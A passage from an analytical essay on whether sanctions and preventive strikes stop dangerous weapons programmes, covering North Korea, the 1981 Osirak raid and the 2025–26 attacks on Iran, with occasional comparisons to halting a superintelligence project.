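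The same eleven governments set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) in October 2024 to do the Panel's work outside the United Nations. Its report *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026) estimated that between 35,600 and 101,280 North Koreans were still working abroad. Nearly all of them were in China and Russia, and some were building military drones in Russian factories. They earned their government between $450 million and $800 million in 2025, well above the country's recorded exports of goods in 2018. The government keeps 80 to 90 per cent of their wages. The team consists of states that support the sanctions, and its wide ranges show how little outsiders know. But even its lowest estimates amount to a large breach by China and Russia, both permanent members of the Council.

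North Korea also gets money through theft, which a trade embargo does nothing to prevent. In February 2025, hackers took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, and the FBI blamed North Korea.

The Korea Times' *N. Korea denounces sanctions report as 'illegal,' calls overseas labor 'legitimate'* (2026) reports that North Korea's foreign ministry accused Western countries of violating the UN Charter's principles of sovereignty and non-interference, and said that no third party could investigate its dealings with other states. This legal argument is weak against the Security Council's sanctions, since North Korea accepted the Council's enforcement powers when it joined the United Nations in 1991. It is stronger against sanctions that the United States and others add on their own.

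Meanwhile the arsenal has grown. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, estimate that by January 2026 North Korea had assembled around 60 warheads and had enough plutonium and enriched uranium for at least 90. The Asia Business Daily's *President Lee* puts the increase at 10 warheads in a year and 30 since 2023. These figures are inferences from satellite pictures and likely production rates. Sanctions may have limited the arsenal's growth, but nobody can observe how large it would have become without them.

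### Why the pressure failed

North Korea depends less on trade than most countries. By South Korean estimates, its goods trade in 2016 equaled roughly a fifth of its economy, compared with about three-fifths in South Korea. Losing most of its exports was therefore painful but survivable. Low dependence on trade cannot be the whole explanation, though, because Iraq lost a far larger share of its income in 1990 and still did not leave Kuwait.

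The political scientist Robert Pape (1997) argues in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* that even unpopular rulers can often protect themselves and their supporters by shifting the burden of sanctions onto opponents or people without political rights. Kim's government can do this because it decides who receives imported fuel and food, and North Koreans cannot vote it out or criticise it in print. Kim's request for sanctions relief in Hanoi suggests that this protection is incomplete.

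China accounted for more than 90 per cent of North Korea's recorded trade even before the strictest sanctions. Beijing dislikes the nuclear programme, but it has more to fear from the regime's collapse, which could send refugees into China and put an American ally on its border. Russia became a second patron after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. It has bought North Korean shells, used North Korean troops, and signed a mutual defence treaty with Kim in 2024. China and Russia vetoed a further round of sanctions in May 2022. The Chinese president, Xi Jinping, visited Pyongyang in June 2026.

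Finally, the government values its weapons above income. North Korean officials have often pointed to Saddam Hussein and Libya's Muammar Gaddafi, who lacked nuclear weapons and lost power after foreign attacks. A foreign ministry spokesperson said sanctions would not affect the country's position as a nuclear weapons state (The Korea Times, *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'*, 2026).

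In January 2020 North Korea closed its borders to keep out Covid-19, and by KOTRA's figures its trade that year fell to about $0.9 billion, some 87 per cent below its 2016 level. No sanctions had cut trade so deeply, yet the government neither fell nor offered to disarm. The closure is an imperfect test of sanctions, because crude oil probably kept flowing from China and the government could reopen the border whenever it chose. Still, it suggests that stricter Chinese enforcement of the trade bans might not have been enough, and that the value Kim places on his weapons matters at least as much as the help he gets.

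North Korea's nuclear programme is more self-sufficient than the rest of its economy. When cheap Soviet oil and fertiliser stopped arriving in the early 1990s, the country's farms and factories failed, and hundreds of thousands of people died in the famine that followed. China now supplies nearly all its crude oil. But North Korea has its own uranium ore, reactor, enrichment plants and engineers, so cutting off trade does little to stop nuclear production, just as it would do little to stop an AI builder that made its own advanced chips. Suppliers had more power over the programme earlier, when North Korea relied on the Soviet Union for its first research reactor and on Pakistan for enrichment technology.

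### A condition for compliance

A simple model shows how these causes combine. Suppose a government puts a value *V* on its programme and suffers a cost *C* from sanctions. If it defies the sanctions, it keeps *V* and pays *C*. If it complies, it loses *V*, and it escapes *C* only if the other side keeps its word, which it believes will happen with probability *p*. Its expected gain from complying is therefore *p* times *C*, and it should comply only if

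*C* × *p* > *V*.

The numbers below are invented, in any unit the government cares about, with *V* fixed at 10.

| Target | Cost of sanctions (*C*) | Belief in relief (*p*) | *C* × *p* | Result when *V* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open economy, trusted promise | 20 | 0.8 | 16 | Complies |
| Open economy, doubted promise | 20 | 0.4 | 8 | Refuses |
| Closed economy, trusted promise | 5 | 0.8 | 4 | Refuses |
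| Closed economy, certain relief | 5 | 1.0 | 5 | Refuses |

An open economy will give in to painful sanctions, but only if it trusts the promise of relief. A closed economy won't give in even if it trusts that promise, unless the sanctions hurt more than twice as much or the programme becomes less valuable.

For North Korea, *C* is low because the country trades little, its rulers are sheltered and China keeps supplies moving. *V* is high because the government thinks its survival depends on the weapons. *p* may also be low, because the Council needs a new resolution to lift its sanctions and any permanent member can veto it. The United States, Australia and the European Union have also imposed separate sanctions over hacking and overseas workers, which might continue even if Kim disarmed.

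A patron also weakens the incentive to comply. If the government expects sanctions to collapse with probability *q* even when it refuses, complying improves its chance of relief by only *p* − *q*, so it complies only if *C* × (*p* − *q*) > *V*. With *C* at 20 and *p* at 0.8, the product falls to 6 when *q* reaches 0.5, and even the open economy refuses. Russia's veto of the Panel gave Kim good reason to raise his estimate of *q*.

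The model treats a government as a single person weighing costs and benefits. It allows only full compliance or none, which leaves out partial bargains like the one Kim proposed in Hanoi. It also leaves out rewards. Under a 1994 agreement, North Korea froze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors. The freeze lasted about eight years, until the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium and the deal collapsed. Aid adds to the left side of the condition without hurting anyone, though other governments may learn that a dangerous programme can bring in aid.

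### How often sanctions work

The best-known count of how often sanctions work comes from Gary Hufbauer's team, whose earlier figures had featured in the American debate over Kuwait. *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007) covers 174 cases from 1914 to 2000. The team scored each case from 1 to 4 for how far the sanctioning country got what it wanted, and from 1 to 4 for how much sanctions contributed, then multiplied the two scores. They counted 9 or more as a success, which requires only that sanctions made a modest contribution to a partly achieved goal. By that standard, sanctions succeeded 34 per cent of the time.

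Success rates varied widely around the average. Sanctions succeeded in about half the cases with limited aims, such as freeing a political prisoner, and in about 30 per cent of those that sought a major change of policy. They succeeded less often against autocracies than against democracies, and less often against enemies than against friends. When they sought a major change by an autocracy, the success rate was 9 per cent, and for a major change by an antagonistic state it was zero. Those last figures rest on few cases, but they fit the compliance condition well, and Hufbauer and colleagues also say that complying may harm a government more than any sanctions can.

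Pape had re-examined an earlier edition of the study, which claimed 40 successes in 115 cases. He credited sanctions only if the target gave in to a significant part of the demand, did so after sanctions were threatened or used, and had no more credible reason for giving in. Only 5 of the 40 met these conditions, about 4 per cent of all the cases. Of the other 35, he found no meaningful concession in 8, judged that 6 were not economic sanctions, and considered 3 unclear. He attributed the remaining 18 to force, including conquests, military threats and foreign-backed coups. The earlier edition had counted India's 1948 blockade of Hyderabad as a success, for example, although Indian troops conquered the territory in four days.

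Pape caught some errors, but his rules also tend to undercount sanctions' successes. If a government gave in soon after a military threat and long after sanctions began, he normally credited force alone, even though years of sanctions might have weakened the government's resolve. He also re-examined only the claimed successes, so his recount could lower the total but never raise it. Kimberly Ann Elliott, one of Hufbauer's co-authors, disputed the recount, and Pape replied in *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*. They mainly disagree over whether sanctions should count as a success when they work alongside force. Pape's question, whether sanctions work without force, is more useful to someone who hopes to avoid force. CNAS's *When Do Economic Sanctions Work Best?* (2019) reports an academic consensus that sanctions produce some meaningful change in about 40 per cent of cases, which is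 a still looser standard.

Both counts may understate the power of sanctions, because governments tend to impose them on the most stubborn opponents, and a state that backs down at an early, private hint of sanctions may never enter the records. That matters little, though, once a state like North Korea has already refused.

Pape also distinguishes sanctions meant to change a government's mind from embargoes meant only to deny it weapons or key materials. Such an embargo can succeed while the target remains defiant. Delaying an endangering state's programme by several years could be worthwhile even if its leaders never agreed to stop, provided that others used the time to make the programme safer or to negotiate.

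### The cost in lives

*Effects of international sanctions on age-specific mortality* (Rodríguez, Rendón and Weisbrot, 2025) compared death rates in 152 countries between 1971 and 2021. It estimates that sanctions imposed by the United States or the European Union without the United Nations caused about 564,000 deaths a year from 2012 to 2021, with a 95 per cent range from 368,000 to 761,000. That is similar to some estimates of yearly deaths from all wars. Across the whole period, children under five made up about half of the deaths that the study attributes to sanctions of every kind.

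Sanctioned countries are often already poor or at war, so a plain comparison with other countries would exaggerate the harm. Rodríguez and colleagues therefore gave more weight to the unsanctioned countries that most resembled the sanctioned ones. They also found that death rates rose only after sanctions began, and kept rising the longer sanctions lasted. As a further test, they used each country's voting record at the United Nations to predict whether the United States or Europe would sanction it. This test works only if countries that vote against the West do not have worse health for other reasons, which is doubtful. The total of half a million deaths is also a statistical estimate that depends on the model, not a count of identified victims.

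The study found no statistical evidence that United Nations sanctions have an effect, but this does not show that they are harmless. Another review, *Direct and indirect effects of economic sanctions on health*, reports that they shorten life expectancy by about 1.2 to 1.4 years on average, which is hard to reconcile with the study's finding. North Korea is under both United Nations and unilateral sanctions, and its government controls the health records, as Saddam's did. Rodríguez and colleagues estimate that unilateral sanctions cause deaths equal to 0.02 per cent of the population a year on average. For about 26 million North Koreans, that would mean some 5,000 deaths a year, though there is no evidence that the average holds there. *The impact of economic sanctions on health and health systems* (Pinna Pintor, Suhrcke and Hamelmann, 2023) notes that governments do not regularly assess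 the risks to health when they impose sanctions.

### From failed sanctions to force

The failure of sanctions to stop a dangerous programme does not by itself justify force. Just war theory, the philosophical tradition on when war is permissible, treats last resort as one condition among several. A war must also have a just cause, a legitimate authority behind it, a right intention, a reasonable chance of success, and benefits in proportion to the harm. Failed sanctions can help to meet the condition of last resort, but not the others. Even after sanctions have failed, war may still be more dangerous than the programme it is meant to stop.

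Using force against North Korea would be disproportionate. About half of South Korea's people live in and around Seoul, and much of that area is within range of North Korean artillery. The Congressional Research Service estimated in 2017 that a war could kill between 30,000 and 300,000 people in its first days, even if North Korea used no nuclear weapons. North Korea now has about 60 nuclear weapons, and defence treaties with China and Russia, both nuclear powers.

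It is not clear that force against North Korea would be a last resort yet. The Security Council never cut off its crude oil, and the 1994 agreement suggests that rewards can at least delay its weapons program. The threat of retaliation has so far kept Kim from using his nuclear weapons. Deterrence would help less against a state building superintelligence, because threats cannot stop a ruler who wants to survive from causing an accident he does not expect.

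It is harder to say how long states should wait for sanctions to work. Successful sanctions lasted 4.4 years on average and failed ones 8.5, according to figures in Cato Unbound, an online magazine. These figures can't be used to set a deadline, because governments have no reason to continue sanctions that have worked, so failures naturally last longer. Neither Article 42 nor the principle of last resort requires states to try sanctions that would clearly be inadequate, and the compliance condition suggests when that judgment is reasonable. If *V* exceeds *C* even when relief is certain, waiting achieves nothing unless the cost is likely to rise or the programme is likely to lose its appeal. If a superintelligence project were a few months from completion, there might be no time to find out whether either would happen.

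Treating force as a last resort also assumes that sanctions do less harm, which is not always true. Al Jazeera's *Sanctions are not a humane alternative to war* describes how earlier sanctions wrecked Iran's health system. A single strike on a half-built, empty data centre might kill far fewer people than ten years of embargo. This is a serious argument for using force sooner, but it depends on the strike not leading to further fighting, and the attacker does not control how the other side responds.

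The failure of sanctions may also be a sign that force would fail. A government that accepts poverty to keep its programme will probably accept bombing too, and rebuild. A patron that breaks an embargo may also send air defences or troops. Pape's recount credited force with 18 outcomes, but he drew those cases from a list of claimed successes, so the count doesn't show how often force fails. He expressly declined to judge whether sanctions can replace war. He does cite a study by Clifton Morgan and Valerie Schwebach, which found that relative military strength affected how disputes ended while sanctions mattered little. That is some evidence that strong states can coerce weak ones, though a weak state with nuclear weapons is a different opponent. Anyone who proposes bombing after sanctions fail still has to show that it would stop the programme.

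## Iraq in 1981 and Iran in 2025–26: strikes on nuclear sites

On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied nuclear reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started up. The raid lasted less than two minutes, and advocates of preventive force have since cited it as evidence that a few bombs can end a dangerous programme. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and on 28 February 2026 they began a far larger war there, which continues. North Korea's government survived the sanctions against it, and the strikes on Iraq and Iran help show whether bombing works better.

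The attackers in these cases feared a weapon the other side did not yet have, so the strikes are a closer parallel to bombing a half-built data centre than the war over Kuwait is. Israeli leaders described an Iraqi or Iranian bomb as a threat to their country's existence. Like North Korea's weapons, such a bomb would have endangered humanity only through a wider nuclear war.

### The raid on Osirak

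Menachem Begin, Israel's prime minister, said Iraq meant to make atomic bombs with the reactor and use them against Israel. He said Israel had to strike before the reactor started up, because bombing it later would have spread radioactive fallout over Baghdad. At the Security Council, Israel claimed self-defence and pointed out that Iraq had considered itself at war with Israel since 1948. Begin also promised that Israel would let no enemy acquire weapons of mass destruction, and commentators named this policy the Begin doctrine.

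Israel had reason to be suspicious of Iraq's nuclear programme. In 1975 Saddam Hussein, then Iraq's vice-president, said that buying the French reactors was the first real step towards an Arab atomic weapon, according to Dan Reiter's *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (2005).

The Council nevertheless rejected Israel's case. *Resolution 487* (UN Security Council, 1981), adopted twelve days after the raid, strongly condemned the attack as a "clear violation" of the UN Charter. It said Iraq had a right to redress and called on Israel to open its own nuclear facilities to international inspection. The resolution does not mention self-defence, but the Council could hardly have found a clear violation if it had accepted Israel's claim of self-defence. All fifteen members, including the United States, voted in favour (UN Security Council, record of the vote,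 1981). They imposed no sanctions, so the condemnation did Israel little harm.

### The treaty that permits five arsenals

The Council also noted that Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and that Israel did not. The treaty, in force since 1970, lets the five permanent members of the Security Council keep their nuclear weapons because they had each exploded a nuclear device before 1967. Every other party promises never to acquire nuclear weapons and lets the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, check that it is not diverting material from civilian use. In return, parties may develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and all of them, including the five, promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

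Israel has never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and outside estimates of its undeclared arsenal run from 90 to 400 warheads. A treaty binds only its members, so Israel does not breach it by having a bomb, whereas Iraq or Iran would. Iranian officials accuse the IAEA of double standards. Its director general, Rafael Grossi, replied in November 2026 that the charge would be fair only if Israel were a member and he treated it differently, according to *غروسي* (2026), a report in the Saudi-owned newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat. His answer is legally correct, but it does not address the moral complaint that a country outside the treaty has bombed two members.

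Under the Nicaragua judgment, a state may arm as it likes unless it has accepted a limit, and Iraq and Iran had accepted one by joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty. An Iranian bomb would therefore not be a purely domestic matter. But the treaty gives no member a right to attack another that breaks it. The IAEA can report a breach to the Security Council, where the five states the treaty allows to have nuclear weapons each hold a veto.

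A member may also withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. An attack by a nuclear-armed state is an obvious candidate.

### Whether the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb

Iraq wanted a type of reactor that could have made enough plutonium for five to eight warheads a year. France refused to sell it one and instead supplied Osirak, a research reactor that was much worse at making plutonium. Even the most sophisticated bomb design needs about 5 kilograms of plutonium. Reiter collects several estimates of how much Osirak could have produced if nobody had intervened, and the last column below divides 5 kilograms by each estimate.

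| Source of estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to make 5 kg |
|---|---|---|
| CIA | 1 kg | 5 years |
| Iraqi scientists | 2 kg | 2.5 years |
| France | 4 kg | 15 months |
| Israel | 8 kg | 7 to 8 months |

The Congressional Research Service, which advises American lawmakers, was even more sceptical and thought that producing enough material for a single warhead would most probably take 10 to 30 years.

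Reiter argues that Iraq could not have diverted the plutonium in secret. French technicians worked at the site every day. To make enough for one weapon, the Iraqis would have had to move highly radioactive uranium rods in or out of the reactor pool some 1,200 times, and they would have used up fuel much faster than normal research requires. France could then have stopped supplying fuel. Roger Richter, a former IAEA official, thought Iraq could have found pretexts to keep inspectors out, as it did for a few months in 1980 after an Iranian air raid. But some French technicians stayed during those months, and the IAEA later accounted for all the fuel.

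After the Israeli raid, Saddam released Jafar Dhia Jafar, Iraq's leading nuclear physicist, who had been in prison since 1979. He told Jafar that Iraq needed to deter Israel and would build a bomb in secret. Reiter reports that the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Iraq stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty so that inspectors could confirm that Osirak lay in ruins, while the weapons work went on elsewhere. Iraq was also fighting Iran throughout these years, so the raid cannot explain all of the growth. But Saddam's words to Jafar link at least part of it to the raid.

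Jeremy Tamsett makes the best case that the raid worked. He argues that without a reactor, Iraq had to enrich uranium, which proved much harder than producing plutonium, and that it still had no bomb when the Gulf War began in 1991. Reiter answers that Tamsett assumes an output of 25 kilograms of plutonium a year, about three times Israel's own estimate. He adds that Iraq had not yet worked out how to design a working bomb, a problem it would have faced with either material. By August 1990 Iraq had one working centrifuge (a machine that enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas) and planned to build 1,000. Jafar expected to have enough uranium for a bomb within a few years.

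*Revisiting Osirak* (2011), by the historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, drew on new Iraqi sources and found that the raid forced Iraq onto a slower technical route but also set off a secret weapons programme that had not existed before. Reiter had thought that Saddam ordered his scientists to build a bomb as early as December 1979, but his source was the memoir of Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi physicist whom several people familiar with the programme accuse of exaggeration or fraud. Braut-Hegghammer's account therefore seems more reliable. She concludes that Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear capability ten years after the raid.

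*The Begin Doctrine*, published by the Israeli research institute INSS, defends the raids on Osirak and on a Syrian reactor in 2007 by their results, and finds that they postponed both programmes for much longer than technical delays alone would have. That is true of Iraq, but the invasion of Kuwait, the defeat that followed and the inspections under Resolution 687 ended its programme, and nobody in Israel could have planned on those events in 1981. The institute also describes the raids as free of casualties, although the attack on Osirak killed a French technician.

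### The strikes on Iran in June 2025

Iran has belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty since 1970 and denies wanting a bomb. In 2015 it agreed with the United States and other powers to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent, a level suitable for power stations, in return for relief from sanctions. President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in 2018 although Iran was complying with it, and Iran later raised its enrichment to 60 per cent. By June 2025 it held 440.9 kilograms of uranium at that level. Weapons normally need uranium enriched to about 90 per cent, but enriching it to 60 per cent takes nearly all of the work needed to reach 90. The International Atomic Energy Agency calculates that the stock would be enough for up to ten weapons if Iran enriched it further.

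Although Iran had the material for a nuclear weapon, American intelligence agencies assessed in March 2025 that it was not building one and that its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had not revived the weapons project he suspended in 2003. On 12 June the IAEA's board found that Iran was breaking its inspection agreement. Iranian and American negotiators were due to meet in Oman three days later.

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025. Its prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said Iran could produce a weapon within a year, perhaps within months. Israeli aircraft hit the enrichment plant at Natanz, missile bases and military commanders, and killed at least 14 nuclear scientists. On 22 June the United States dropped its largest conventional bombs on Natanz and on Fordow, an enrichment plant deep under a mountain, and fired cruise missiles at Isfahan. Iran's government reported more than 1,000 deaths,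 and Iranian missiles killed about 30 people in Israel before a ceasefire on 24 June. The Security Council met several times but adopted no resolution.

Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear programme. In a leaked early assessment, the Pentagon's intelligence agency estimated that they had delayed it by a few months. The Pentagon later claimed a delay of one to two years.

### The war since February 2026

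On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked again, while talks with Iran were under way. On the first day they killed Khamenei and several other senior officials. Israel's defence minister called the attack pre-emptive. Trump spoke of nuclear weapons and missiles, but also of overthrowing the government, its killing of protesters in January and its support for armed groups abroad. Only some of these aims concerned the nuclear programme. The official nuclear case was also not very consistent, because Trump had told Congress that month that Iran had restarted a programme he had earlier declared obliterated. By then the IAEA could no longer track Iran's uranium, but it had found no evidence that Iran was making a weapon.

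Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel and at American allies around the Gulf. It also blocked the Strait of Hormuz, which caused the largest disruption to oil supplies on record. The war has caused thousands of civilian and military casualties. The UN Secretary-General and many governments condemned the American and Israeli attack. The Security Council did not, and any attempt would have faced an American veto. The Council condemned Iran's strikes on the Gulf states in Resolution 2817. In 1981 the United States had joined the other fourteen members in condemning Israel's raid on a single Iraqi reactor.

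The heaviest fighting wound down in April. Al-Monitor's *UN says Iran nuclear pledge needs 'very strong' verification* (2026) reports that after a preliminary agreement in June, Grossi said any Iranian promise not to build a bomb would need strong checks. The ceasefire collapsed in July. On 12 November Trump suggested he no longer needed a deal. Hindustan Times' *JD Vance meets Qatari, Emirati officials as US seeks unified message* (2026) reports that in early December the American vice-president was coordinating messages to Tehran through Gulf governments, while Washington kept declining Emirati offers to arrange talks with Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, said Iran was still ready for dialogue even though the other side had "attacked us three times" during earlier talks.

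### What inspectors can still see

Before June 2025, IAEA inspectors worked in Iran almost daily. Since then they have visited the Bushehr power station, but Iran has kept them out of the bombed sites. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* describes an IAEA report of 13 November 2026, in which Grossi wrote that the agency could not verify the location or condition of the 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. The agency had also lost track of about 8,600 kilograms of less enriched uranium. It could therefore no longer conclude that Iran had not diverted any uranium.

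One Iranian enrichment plant has never been inspected. *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile after losing access* (Weiss, 2026) relays a Reuters account of the same report. Iran told the agency about the plant, at Isfahan, on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began that day. Diplomats suspect that the plant is in a network of tunnels where Iran also keeps highly enriched uranium. Satellite images show vehicles moving nearby but cannot show what is inside the tunnels.

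Some evidence favours the strikes. Grossi told the Security Council in late October that the agency had seen no attempt since June 2025 to repair or rebuild any of the damaged facilities, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026). This suggests that fear of another attack has held Iran back, or that it lacks the means to rebuild. Iran may also have moved its work to places the agency does not know about, as Iraq did after 1981.

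Iran argues that normal inspections are "materially impracticable" while it is under attack, according to *Routine nuclear inspections 'impossible' amid aggression* (2026), from its state broadcaster, Press TV. In November Kazem Gharibabadi, a deputy foreign minister, ruled out access to the damaged sites until the war had ended for good and Iran's conditions had been met. He suspected that the request for access was meant to find out how well American weapons had worked. Iranian officials also complain that military attacks followed critical IAEA findings in both 2025 and 2026.

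IAEA chief Rafael Grossi says Iran is legally obliged to give inspectors access, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). He has the better legal case, since the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member leave but not stay in and suspend inspections indefinitely. Still, Iran's fears are not absurd, and the IAEA has acknowledged that the attacks created an unprecedented situation. Inspectors and Iran agreed in Cairo in September 2025 on how to handle safety and contamination at the bombed sites, but Iran now wants a wider political settlement before it grants access. In September 2026 the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*.

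### The legal dispute

Most international lawyers who examined the strikes found them unlawful. Even under the *Caroline* test, which is looser than the wording of Article 51, a state must face an imminent attack and have no other way to stop it. Before Iran could attack Israel with a nuclear weapon, it would have had to decide to build one, finish it and then decide to use it. In 2025, American intelligence agencies had not found that Iran had taken even the first step, deciding to build one. Negotiators were also about to meet, so it is hard to argue that force was the only means left.

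The best legal defence of the June strikes is that Israel and Iran were already at war, so Israel did not have to show that an Iranian attack was imminent. Iran had fired more than 300 drones and missiles at Israel in April 2024 and about 180 ballistic missiles that October. It had also armed Hezbollah in Lebanon and the Houthis in Yemen, who had attacked Israel repeatedly. On that view, Israel needed no new legal basis for each battle and could bomb Iran's weapons industry as it might in any war.

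But self-defence allows a state to halt or repel an attack, and by June 2025 more than seven months had passed since the last direct exchange of fire. Iran had presented its barrages as responses to Israeli strikes on its consulate in Damascus and on leaders of Hamas and Hezbollah, so each side could blame the other for starting the conflict. Under the Nicaragua judgment, arming a foreign group does not by itself count as an armed attack. In 1981 the Security Council condemned the raid even though it had been told that Iraq was formally at war with Israel. As a defence of the 2026 war, the argument depends partly on the fighting of June 2025, which Israel had begun. If that fighting could justify the later war, a government could give itself a right to attack a second time by having attacked before.

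The United States told the Security Council in June 2025 that it had acted in collective self-defence with Israel. Israel was under missile fire by then and wanted American help, so the formal conditions were easy to meet. But Iran was firing in response to Israel's attack. If that attack was unlawful, Iran was the state with a right of self-defence, and Israel could not gain one by provoking a response. Iran's right would not have covered attacks on civilians, still less strikes on Gulf states that had taken no part in the war. Those states could lawfully defend themselves and ask others to help, but their right to do so cannot justify the attack that started the war.

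Other defenders would treat a threat as imminent when a state has its last good chance to act against it. In the strongest version of their case, June 2025 may have been that chance. Iran's leaders had long called for Israel to disappear, and they held uranium that a small hidden plant could turn into bombs. Once they had a few bombs, they could deter any attempt to take them away.

The objection is that this argument replaces evidence of an attack with evidence of an ability to attack. If, to use invented figures, Iran had a 30 per cent chance of building a bomb and then a 5 per cent chance of using it against a country with its own nuclear arsenal, the chance of a nuclear attack would be 0.3 × 0.05, or 1.5 per cent. A small country might reasonably find that intolerable, but an attack with a 1.5 per cent chance of happening at some unknown date is not imminent in any ordinary sense. India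 and Pakistan could each have used the same argument against the other.

The figures would look different for superintelligence, which is one reason advocates of stopping it by force have cited the June 2025 strikes as a precedent. If critics of superintelligence are right, the second step in the calculation would not require anyone to make a hostile choice. That would strengthen the case for acting early, but the case would then depend on the critics being right, and it would still lack a legal basis.

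A wider rule could still become law if enough states accepted it. Reactions so far suggest that too few do. No Security Council member voted in support of Israel's legal claim in 1981, and many governments condemned the 2026 attack.

### Whether an unlawful strike can be right

Someone can accept all of this and still think that a strike was morally justified. On this argument, the law's purpose is to protect people from war. A ban on force usually does that, but a government might foresee a rare case in which obeying the ban would let millions die and a veto blocked the only body able to grant an exception. A driver may run a red light to get a dying passenger to hospital without believing that red lights should be optional. If a raid as brief as the one on Osirak had really prevented a nuclear war, it would be a strong candidate for such an exception.

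This argument holds only if the strike works, since a government that breaks the law for the sake of a result must be judged by that result. The evidence from Iraq suggests that the raid may have left Saddam more determined to get a bomb. The attacker is also the least reliable judge of its own case. Israel acted in 1981 on an estimate of plutonium output eight times the CIA's, and in 2025 on a reading of Iran's intentions that American intelligence did not share. Both judgments may have been sincere, and an attacker with many enemies has some reason to assume the worst, but its mistakes harm other people.

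The moral argument is much weaker for the war of 2026. Bombing a reactor before it is fuelled harms few people, but killing a country's leaders and fighting its armed forces for months harms a great many. In this case, they included people far away who faced shortages and higher prices. Trump also had several aims besides the nuclear programme. An emergency exception for preventing a nuclear war cannot cover a war to change a government or gain access to oil, even if that war also does some damage to centrifuges.

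A government facing a genuine emergency could show it by publishing its evidence, striking only the dangerous facility, submitting to an inquiry afterwards and compensating the victims. The Security Council said in 1981 that Iraq was entitled to redress. A government that claims a moral exception has no good reason to refuse to pay, since the cost would seem small compared with the catastrophe it had averted.

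### What bombs can destroy

Attacks on nuclear sites are rare, as Matthew Fuhrmann observes in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, so general conclusions rest on a handful of cases, which differ greatly. In 1981 Iraq had one large reactor, which it had bought abroad and could not replace without a willing supplier. By 2025 Iran had spent decades learning to mine and enrich uranium and to build its own centrifuges, and had spread the work over several sites.

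In 2011, Braut-Hegghammer used this difference to forecast how countries would respond to an attack, in the Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*. A country at the beginning of its nuclear work may find that rebuilding costs too much and give up. A country partway along might give up or rebuild. One that already knows how to make its own bomb material can rebuild fastest, and its officials have the strongest interest in continuing. She named Iran as a country that an attack might lead to build a bomb sooner. Fifteen years later, nobody can say whether she was right, because the evidence needed to tell is in places the IAEA cannot visit.

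Buildings, power supplies and centrifuges are vulnerable to bombing, and Iran lost a great deal of all three. Iran's highly enriched uranium weighs less than half a tonne without containers, so a few trucks could have moved it. Knowledge is even harder to destroy. Israel tried to do so by killing scientists, but Iran has many others who can teach successors. An AI project would have similar strengths and weaknesses. A large data centre needs so much electricity that it is hard to hide, and advanced chips are difficult to replace. But the trained system is a set of files, which its builders could copy to another country before an attack.

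Delaying a bomb is valuable, but a strike can also change whether the target wants one. Suppose a government has a 20 per cent chance of trying to build a bomb and would need two years to do it. A strike increases the time needed to five years but also raises the chance of an attempt to 60 per cent. These numbers are invented, and the example assumes that the government decides at once and succeeds if it tries.

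| Years from now | Chance of a bomb without a strike | Chance of a bomb after a strike |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 20% | 0% |
| 6 | 20% | 60% |

The strike looks like a success in the third year but a disaster in the sixth. It is worthwhile only if something lowers the 60 per cent in between, such as an agreement, a change of government or inspections that catch any attempt. If the government would have built a bomb anyway, the strike does no harm in this respect and the delay is pure gain. Much of the disagreement over Osirak and Iran is therefore about what the target would have done if left alone.

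Bombing can also make the later remedies harder to obtain. In the simple model of sanctions applied to North Korea, a government complies only if it trusts the other side to keep its promises. Iran was attacked during negotiations, three times by its president's count, so it has less reason to trust an American offer now than it had in 2024. Some Iranian politicians want to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The strike that killed Khamenei also removed the man best placed to uphold his religious ruling against nuclear weapons.

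Repeated bombing is one answer to these problems. If an attacker can see every attempt to rebuild and easily destroy it, it hardly matters whether the target wants to rebuild. The absence of visible repairs in Iran is some evidence for this strategy. But the strategy requires good intelligence for as long as the danger lasts, and the strikes have led to the loss of international inspectors. It would also fail against a programme that needed to succeed only once, as a superintelligence project might.

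Trump sought a more lasting solution in February 2026 by calling for the overthrow of Iran's government. Iran's supreme leader died on the first day of the strikes, and his son Mojtaba succeeded him. The Islamic Republic remains in power and is still keeping the inspectors out.

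## Iraq, 2003, and a proposal to put preventive force under institutions

Iran's government outlasted the attacks of 2025 and 2026, but Iraq's fell within three weeks of the American-led invasion of March 2003. The invaders had come to remove weapons that did not exist, and the invasion is the best-documented false positive in the recent history of preventive force. In *The Preventive Use of Force* (2004), the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane proposed a procedure that might catch such mistakes before a war and would punish them afterwards.

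### A war over weapons that did not exist

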